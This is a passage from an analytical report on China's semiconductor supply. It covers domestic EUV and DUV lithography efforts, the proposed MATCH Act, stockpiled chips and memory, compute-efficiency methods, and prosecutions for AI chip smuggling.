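SMIC prints all of its advanced chips on machines from ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines stockpiled before the restrictions, not to a domestic breakthrough. Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). China can therefore make its own chips and still be vulnerable to a cutoff of machines, parts and repairs.

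Only machines built in China from Chinese parts would end that dependence. Chinese toolmakers have done well in etching and cleaning, but a TrendForce analyst quoted in Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) calls lithography the most significant bottleneck left. China needs both immersion DUV and EUV machines. Immersion DUV machines, which SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Building its own would let China make more of the chips it already makes, and EUV machines would let it make better ones.

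### How an EUV machine works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for immersion DUV. To produce it, ASML's machines drip molten tin into a vacuum chamber and hit the droplets with a powerful laser 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma reaches about 200,000°C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It gives off EUV light in all directions, and a large curved mirror collects part of that light.

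Air absorbs EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a near-vacuum. A thin flow of hydrogen helps keep tin off the mirrors. Glass absorbs EUV light too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. They guide the beam to the mask, which is itself a patterned mirror, and then shrink the reflected pattern onto the wafer. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the light at each reflection. Less than 3% is left after ten reflections, so the source has to be very powerful.

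During the exposure, one stage carries the mask and another carries the wafer, and their movements have to match to within about a nanometre. The light changes the chemistry of the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A developer then washes away part of the resist, and the remaining pattern guides the etching.

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The mirrors, made by Zeiss, are probably the hardest part to copy. If one were the size of the Earth, its flaws would be narrower than a hair, according to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025), which means the flaws on the real mirror are smaller than an atom. Engineers who take a mirror apart can learn what it is made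 of, but not how Zeiss polished it or measured errors that small. Each mirror takes months to make. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them, and the subsidiary supplies its EUV parts only to ASML.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Chinese engineers have nonetheless built a machine that produces EUV light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished it early that year. The team includes former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved. The machine had not yet made a working chip. The government wants it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

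ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The Shenzhen prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, because the team failed to match ASML's compact design and made the machine much larger to get more power. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics. An institute in Changchun got the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

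The prototype also relies on foreign parts. The team took some from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon of Japan. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together, with a camera filming each desk and a bonus for success. Using these parts is a sensible way to learn, but China couldn't equip several fabs with them.

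All of this rests on unnamed sources, though Huawei has since confirmed part of it. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, said China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), but he gave no date.

### Light, patterns, chips and production

An EUV machine has to produce light, then print a test pattern, and then help make a working chip, which needs dozens of layers, all aligned with one another. Volume production needs many machines that run day and night, with few enough defects that most of the chips work. News reports often treat any EUV milestone as if it meant that China could soon make advanced chips.

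Producing EUV light is the milestone with the most public evidence. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by graduates of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a 15-watt light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that Langdao didn't switch it on. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese, that the source can run for more than 100 hours, and that commercialising the technology will take another three to five years.

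Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured the 15 watts at the plasma, before any losses in the collecting mirror. Langdao's other figures support this. Its laser is 1,000 watts, and a little over 2% of that becomes EUV light, or about 20 watts at the plasma. ASML measures after the mirror, where the light leaves the source. Early machines in its NXE:3400 series had 125 to 150 watts there, and Tom's Hardware considers even that far too little for volume production.

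A printed pattern wouldn't prove much either. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, notes in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that the South Korean firm Esol could also say it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern. Esol makes sources for inspection equipment, and nobody expects it to rival ASML. Ahn thinks China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need results to show. The announcements may still be true, but these motives are a good reason to wait for wafers from a working fab.

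### How long the remaining steps might take

ASML is the only company that has gone from an EUV prototype to volume production. It built its first working prototype in 2001. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006 to 2008, a full prototype of a production machine in 2010, and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Chipmakers sold the first chips made with its EUV machines in 2019, and TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020.

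The result depends on which of ASML's machines the Shenzhen prototype resembles:

| Starting point | Time ASML needed | Same pace from China's position |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's first prototype, 2001 | 18 years to commercial chips | 2043 |
| ASML's patents in 2004 | 15 years to volume production | 2041 |
| Demonstration machines, 2006–2008 | 12 to 14 years to 5 nm production | 2037–2039 |

The AI Futures Project prefers the demonstration machines as a comparison. The patent comparison comes from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, who judged in September 2026 that China's light-source and laser technology was about where ASML's stood in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The date of 2041 adds ASML's fifteen years to 2026, but UBS says only that China won't have a viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. Even the earliest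 row may be generous to China, since ASML's demonstration machines didn't rely on parts from a more advanced competitor.

One company's history isn't enough to predict a precise date, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that EUV works and roughly how. ASML tried xenon before it settled on tin, but China can start with tin. Former ASML engineers bring knowledge that isn't in patents, and sources told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without them. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML's systems several times. The state can also pay for parts that no private supplier would develop, and the current round of its main chip fund has $48 billion to invest.

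AI may also help China develop EUV machines. It could write some of the millions of lines of code they run on, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. Engineers would still have to polish mirrors and test machines on real wafers, and AI would probably speed up that work much less.

Tsinghua researchers hope to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin plasma. Tom's Hardware describes this as an academic project that would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. Even if it succeeded, China would still need the mirrors, stages and resist.

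China's main disadvantage is its suppliers. Zeiss and TRUMPF led their fields before they worked on EUV, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. Chinese firms have barely started research on EUV resist. ASML also had TSMC, Samsung and Intel to test its machines, and all three invested in the company. SMIC has less experience making the most advanced chips, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn said that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never got EUV to work commercially.

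To reach volume production by 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML at least twelve. If China took half as long as ASML did to get from demonstration machines to volume production, it would get there in 2031 or 2032. One could argue for that pace in the light source, where former ASML staff and published research help most, but there is no evidence of it in optics. The late 2030s are a reasonable central estimate, and the early 2030s an optimistic one. A working chip in 2028 or 2030 is much more plausible, but it would add almost nothing to the number of AI chips China can make.

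SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel sounds more optimistic. He predicts fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. But the AI Futures Project points out that ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 until 2019. Even if Patel is right, volume production could still be more than a decade away.

### China's own DUV machines

China is much closer to an immersion DUV machine. In July 2026 a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing them, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna had absorbed teams from the two main Chinese lithography firms, the state-backed SMEE and the Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters expected deliveries by the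 end of the year, but *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the first five had arrived by 30 July.

Five machines is a small number to call "mass production", as Reuters did. ASML planned to ship about 130 immersion systems in 2026, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Information. Aishengna's machines are slower and less well built than ASML's, and some critical parts still come from Japan. Fabs may need many months to qualify the machines, which means proving that they can print wafers reliably enough for production.

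Forecasts for these machines give different dates for different milestones. UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion DUV machines between 2028 and 2031. The AI Futures Project expects China to reach a harder goal, large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines, in the mid-2030s. Aishengna's machine is in the 28 nm class. To print 7 nm chips, it would have to align repeated passes far more exactly than a 28 nm chip requires. ASML took eight years to get from a comparable machine to one that could do this, and TSMC needed three more years to start selling 7 nm chips.

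Aishengna's start doesn't change the second forecast much, because the AI Futures Project had already assumed a Chinese 28 nm machine would be in mass production by 2027. Evidence that SMIC uses many of these machines for real orders would change it. Chinese fabs have usually avoided domestic lithography machines. SMEE built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 and has never sold it commercially. Fabs now have more reason to try domestic machines because, according to TrendForce, the authorities approve new fabs only if they use a minimum share of Chinese equipment.

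Chinese lithography machines could help make AI chips before they can print the finest layers. Even a 7 nm chip has many layers with wider lines, especially in the upper wiring. If SMIC printed those layers on Chinese machines, it could keep more of its ASML machines for the layers that Chinese machines can't print.

### If parts and servicing stop

In a full cutoff, the imported DUV machines would keep working at first, but their lasers wear out with use, and their lenses and stages need regular adjustment. Chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers to limit interruptions and improve the machines' performance (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Without that help, alignment would probably suffer first. That would hurt 7 nm chips more than 28 nm ones, because 7 nm chips need repeated passes.

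Chinese fabs would then strip some machines to repair others. With at least 340 machines, they would have plenty to take parts from, and Beijing could reserve the best machines for AI chips. At the higher yield discussed earlier, a year's supply of Ascend 950 processors takes only about six weeks of China's advanced capacity. A shrinking set of machines could therefore support AI chip production for some time if China made fewer chips for phones and cars. If yields are as low as American Affairs reports, China would have far less capacity to spare.

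Any estimate of how quickly the machines would fail is a guess. As a rough benchmark, the twenty machines Aishengna plans to build in 2027 would replace about 6% of the 340. If fabs lost more than that each year, the total would fall at that rate of production. Aishengna's machines can't replace ASML's best ones, and the company might not be able to build twenty without Japanese parts.

Photoresist could run short sooner. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Chinese-built machines also need resist, as Dutch ones do, so a cutoff would work far better if Japan joined.

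A ban on servicing might also help Aishengna. A lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein expects that the ASML machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. China would be giving up working machines to learn how to build new ones, which would leave it worse off in the short run but possibly better off over ten years.

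### The MATCH Act

ASML can still sell some immersion machines in China. The Dutch government has required licences for ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i models since September 2024, and fabs can use the 1980i to make 7 nm chips. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would end most of this trade. According to Rep. Baumgartner's office (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*), it would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China, including to fabs that make only older chips. It would also restrict almost everything sold to fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC.

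Washington would first have to ask its allies to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the Commerce Department would impose the rules on their companies. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would let the department claim authority over any foreign product with any controlled American content. ASML could hardly avoid the rules, since its light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company it bought in 2013.

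Lawmakers have softened the bill's provision on servicing. The version first introduced in the US Congress called for a policy of denying licences to service machines at the listed fabs. By early December the bill would require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines but would not ban servicing outright, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The concession is smaller than it seems, because once ASML needs a licence for each repair, officials can end servicing by refusing licences, without a new law. China's existing machines would then depend on American licences, as its purchases of Nvidia chips do.

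The bill is not yet law. In early December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands was working to stop the restrictions. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would help Chinese competitors advance faster.

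Dassen is probably right that a cutoff would help Chinese lithography companies, since earlier controls helped China's other toolmakers. But China would lose access to new ASML machines within a year and might wait until the mid-2030s for Chinese machines that can replace them at 7 nm.

The House committee's version gives allies 240 days to comply, with a possible 60-day extension. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the new controls would take effect between late August and late October 2027. It also requires officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they grant the extension, because Chinese fabs would have a strong incentive to buy machines and parts before the controls begin.

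## Living off stocks and getting more from fewer chips

Chinese companies bought large amounts of foreign memory and machinery before successive rounds of controls, and Huawei obtained processors from TSMC despite the controls. Chinese engineers have also become good at getting more out of weak hardware. These stockpiles and skills would help China endure a cutoff, but they wouldn't restore supply, because Huawei uses up its stock of parts as it builds chips, and better software doesn't add any.

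### Chips, processors, memory and machines

Most of China's finished AI chips are already running in data centres, and a cutoff wouldn't switch them off. The 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted would keep working for years, apart from those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's share of the world total would still fall quickly, because everyone else would keep buying. If China's stock stayed the same, adding Nvidia's expected output for 2026 to ChinaTalk's world total would cut China's share from 14% to about 6.5%.

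Huawei also stockpiled unpackaged processors from TSMC. It couldn't order from TSMC openly, so in 2024 it bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. A teardown exposed the scheme that October, and TSMC says it has since halted production and sales of those chips, Notebookcheck reports.

CSIS estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number above 2.9 million. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million of these chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months. If they were right, the stock ran out by the summer of 2026.

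Memory was easier to stockpile, because Chinese companies could buy it legally until the end of 2024. The American plan to restrict HBM leaked that August, according to a CSIS passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. BIS announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China between those two dates and 11.4 million in all. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each.

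Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of these memory stacks and that packaging faults ruined a fifth of the memory it used. After subtracting what Huawei used in production in late 2024 and 2025, it estimates that Huawei began 2026 with enough memory for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei had saved enough for another 150,000 by using smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up all of this memory in 2026.

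Patel and colleagues had expected the memory to run out sooner, by the end of 2025. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. Huawei now expects to ship 1.5 million, but about half of them are 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM and have only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models. They were roughly right about how many chips China could equip with HBM, but they underestimated Huawei's willingness to sell a chip without it.

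China's largest remaining stock is machinery. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that most of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. The memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools, expecting the United States to blacklist it that year. The United States never did, so CXMT could keep buying.

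Allies' delays in matching US restrictions have made stockpiling easier. When Washington restricts a type of machine, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Patel and colleagues say Chinese companies use the gap to rush through years' worth of orders.

Chinese fabs don't publish what spare parts they hold. Tom's Hardware reports that they have been preparing for a servicing ban by hiring third-party engineers and rebuilding older ASML machines with grey-market parts. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers aren't allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that this allied help keeps China's existing machines running. It also means the fabs have less practice at maintaining machines without the toolmakers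 than they might otherwise have.

### Why a stock of machines is worth more

A stock of chips runs out sooner if demand is growing. Suppose that China has 2 units of chips in store when a cutoff begins, and needs 1 unit in the first year and 3 in the second. In the second year it uses a quarter of a unit each month, so the unit left after the first year lasts four months. The stock runs out after 16 months, whereas it would have lasted two years at the first year's rate. Doubling the initial stock to 4 units would add only eight months.

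Tripling is a little faster than the recent trend, in which the computing power of new AI chips worldwide has grown 2.5-fold. If demand grew at that rate, the 2 units would last about 17 months.

Stored parts also go out of date. Most of the stockpiled Samsung memory is HBM2E, an older type that doesn't fit Huawei's newer 950DT, so Huawei can use it only to make more of its 2025 chip, the 910C.

Chipmaking machines keep producing chips. At last year's capacity of 30,000 advanced wafers a month and 14 good 910C dies per wafer, Chinese fabs could replace all 2.9 million TSMC dies in about seven months. At the lower yield reported in American Affairs, they would need a year. They could then make as many again the next year, or switch to a better design. Using all their capacity for Ascends would mean giving up phone chips, but Patel and colleagues note that Xiaomi and Oppo can still get phone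 chips from TSMC, which leaves SMIC freer to make AI chips. A full cutoff would probably end Xiaomi and Oppo's access to TSMC too.

If a full cutoff began now, China would have few TSMC dies and little foreign HBM left, but it could use its hundreds of lithography machines for as long as it could maintain them. SMIC's machines make processors, though, so new HBM would depend on CXMT's tools.

### Doing less arithmetic for each answer

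Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put more emphasis on saving computing power by compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them without retraining every parameter. The timing is consistent with the controls causing this shift, but other pressures to cut costs could have had the same effect.

One of the biggest savings in computation comes from using only part of a model at a time. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it does roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model that size.

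DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million H800 GPU hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. That figure covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so it is far below what DeepSeek spent developing the model.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation much more than they reduce memory use. In a 671-billion-parameter model, all the parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, which requires the memory of at least six 910Cs. This limits the benefit for China, where high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer than processors.

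Lower-precision arithmetic lets a chip do more work. A chip can store a number in 16 bits, 8 or even 4, and shorter numbers take up less memory and need less circuitry to multiply. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Rounding errors grow as the numbers get shorter, so engineers keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, but on Nvidia chips. Huawei's 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used, so Huawei's customers couldn't get the full benefit of the method until the 950 arrived.

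Better serving software can matter as much as either method. A chip that handles many users in a batch can use each reading of the model's parameters for all of them. In one SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia GB300 chips produced 1,920 tokens per second each with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's less mature software probably has more room for such gains.

### Joining weaker chips together

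Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking many of them into large systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks, and any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. According to SemiAnalysis's 2025 figures, the system performs about 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a 72-chip Nvidia rack from the same period. It draws nearly four times the power, so each operation takes about 2.3 times as much electricity.

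Cheap, plentiful electricity makes this inefficiency tolerable, provided China can get enough chips. The system draws about 560 kW, or roughly 1.5 kW per chip. At an illustrative price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one chip all year would cost about $900, compared with $20,000 or more for a new Ascend.

The new SuperPoD is much larger, with 8,192 chips arranged in eight pods of 16 racks, each rack holding 64 chips. At 4-bit precision, it can do about 17 times as much arithmetic per second as a 72-chip rack of Nvidia B300s, but it uses 114 times as many chips. Huawei's estimated 2026 output of Ascend 950s would fill only about 130 of these systems.

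Mixture-of-experts models suit such a system fairly well because engineers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores only a few. The chips must exchange many messages, but Huawei says that 96% of these are only two bytes long, so slow links matter less than in other work. But Epoch AI finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that large systems make up for weaker chips. Large systems also have more switches and optical cables that can fail.

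### Does efficiency defeat a cutoff?

The usual reply is that American companies can use the same methods on more chips. Epoch AI argues, for example, that any technique that reduced Huawei's need for fast memory would also reduce Nvidia's. The reply is stronger because DeepSeek publishes its models and many of its methods, while the leading American labs keep most of theirs secret.

But a follower doesn't need as many chips as the leader used. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. An earlier estimate, covering 2012 to 2023, was three times less. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the AI safety institute MIRI, puts the figure for catching up at 16 to 60 times, based on models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter objected that this result depends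 heavily on a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute that almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. This is a good objection, so sixfold is the safer figure.

These rates give a rough idea of how far behind a cutoff would leave China. If the Americans have R times as much computing power and the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then

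delay in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

China has about a seventh of America's computing power, so R is 7 today. In the table, China's computing power stays constant while America's grows 2.5-fold a year, which raises R to about 44 after two years.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Delay in matching today's American models | Delay in matching American models of two years from now |
|---|---|---|
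| 3-fold | 21 months | 41 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 8 months | 16 months |

In every row, Chinese developers would keep improving but fall further behind. At the sixfold rate, each year of cutoff adds about six months to the delay. The real delays could be longer, because the calculation assumes Chinese developers learn every American method immediately and can use it equally well on their own chips.

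Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 support the case for efficiency. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss and scored 127 and 149.

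Those figures alone don't show that chips matter less, since reinforcement learning takes computing power too. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave stronger evidence in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply there that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

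China has enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 H100s could complete one in three months if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Those chips would supply little more than 1% of the computing power ChinaTalk attributes to China, though that total is spread among many companies and includes many slow chips. A well-supplied Chinese developer that knew Anthropic's methods could therefore still train a model as large as most of 2026's Claudes after a full cutoff.

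Finding better algorithms also takes chips. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, but counts computing power for experiments among the things that produce better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how long a task AI agents can complete. In their model, slower growth in computing power also slows algorithmic progress, so task length grows more slowly. The data can't show how strong this link is, because computing power and task length both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025.

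Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the older LSTM design by a wider margin as models grew. A Chinese lab limited to small experiments might not see the full value of such a method, and would gain less from copying it.

Efficiency gains help most with uses that need only an adequate model. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford HAI figures cited by Jin and colleagues. A company that wants to translate documents or sort customer complaints can wait a year for a cheap model and lose little. Even in a full cutoff, China's existing chips could serve many more such users each year. Waiting would do far more harm in cyber operations or AI research, where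 a country competes directly with rivals that have newer models and enough chips to run many more copies of them.

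## Smuggling, orders through intermediaries, and computing rented abroad

Chinese companies still get access to foreign chips without American licences. Smugglers bring finished Nvidia chips into China, which breaks American law. Chinese designers order chips from foreign foundries, which was legal only for weaker chips. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which the industry treated as legal until a new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

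Renting supplied more of China's computing than any other source. ChinaTalk estimates that it provided about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, compared with 904,000 from Chinese chip companies, 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies, and 452,000 smuggled in.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

Nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so estimates start from indictments and journalists' conversations with dealers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, produced a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 by multiplying the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sold. ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as one H100 and ran its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives higher figures, mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s.

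| H100-equivalents smuggled (90% range) | ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.35 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

(Epoch AI's yearly medians don't add up exactly to its median for the total.)

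Epoch AI combines two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first adds up the chips in every public allegation of diversion from the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales it up to 530,000 by assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade. The second follows CNAS's method of multiplying the number of dealers by the sales of each, and gives 700,000.

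The assumption about detection matters most. Epoch AI bases it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the list of allegations. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the chips missing from a data centre in Malaysia are in China.

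Customs records offer some independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A sixfold gap in the product that smugglers most want is suspicious, although two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

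By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, slightly faster than the world's supply of new AI chips grew. The number of smuggled chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000, and the rest of the increase in computing power came from better chips. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell chips, which include the B200, at the very end of 2024, and smugglers already had B200s on their way to China by April 2025.

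Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). ChinaTalk thinks this could make smuggled chips hard to run in large clusters, though it isn't clear how well other engineers can repair them. C4ADS (2026), a group that traces illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes as probable buyers. Selling the chips inside China isn't a crime there, so enforcement has to happen elsewhere.

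### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over the largest alleged smuggling scheme so far. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for auditors checking on the servers.

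One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the third defendant is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro itself.

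The other American cases are smaller:

- In August 2025, the authorities arrested two people in California whom they accused of sending chips to China through Malaysia (Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* (2025)).
- In November 2025, prosecutors charged four more people in Florida (Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested*). The buyer in that case was a property company that, prosecutors say, had never completed a property deal.
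- In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Houston man and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Investigators seized more than $50 million of chips in the wider operation, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025).
- In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over a $170 million order for 750 servers, which one of them had placed in 2023 on behalf of a Thai company (Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*).
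- Later in 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

Taiwan has begun prosecuting too, and in August 2026 it charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers containing B300s. Of these, 74 reached China, most through Indonesia, and 56 never left Taiwan, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for four of the defendants, compared with a maximum of 20 years in the United States for conspiring to break its export controls.

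Taiwanese prosecutors had to use other laws because sending AI chips to China without permission isn't yet a crime in Taiwan. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October 2026 that Taiwan would criminalize such exports by adding AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. Kung gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. The change matters because Super Micro's servers passed through its facilities in Taiwan on their way to the Southeast Asian buyer.

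In most of these cases, investigators stepped in after the chips had gone. A conviction can break up a network and deter others, but it doesn't recover the chips.

### Chinese designs made in foreign fabs

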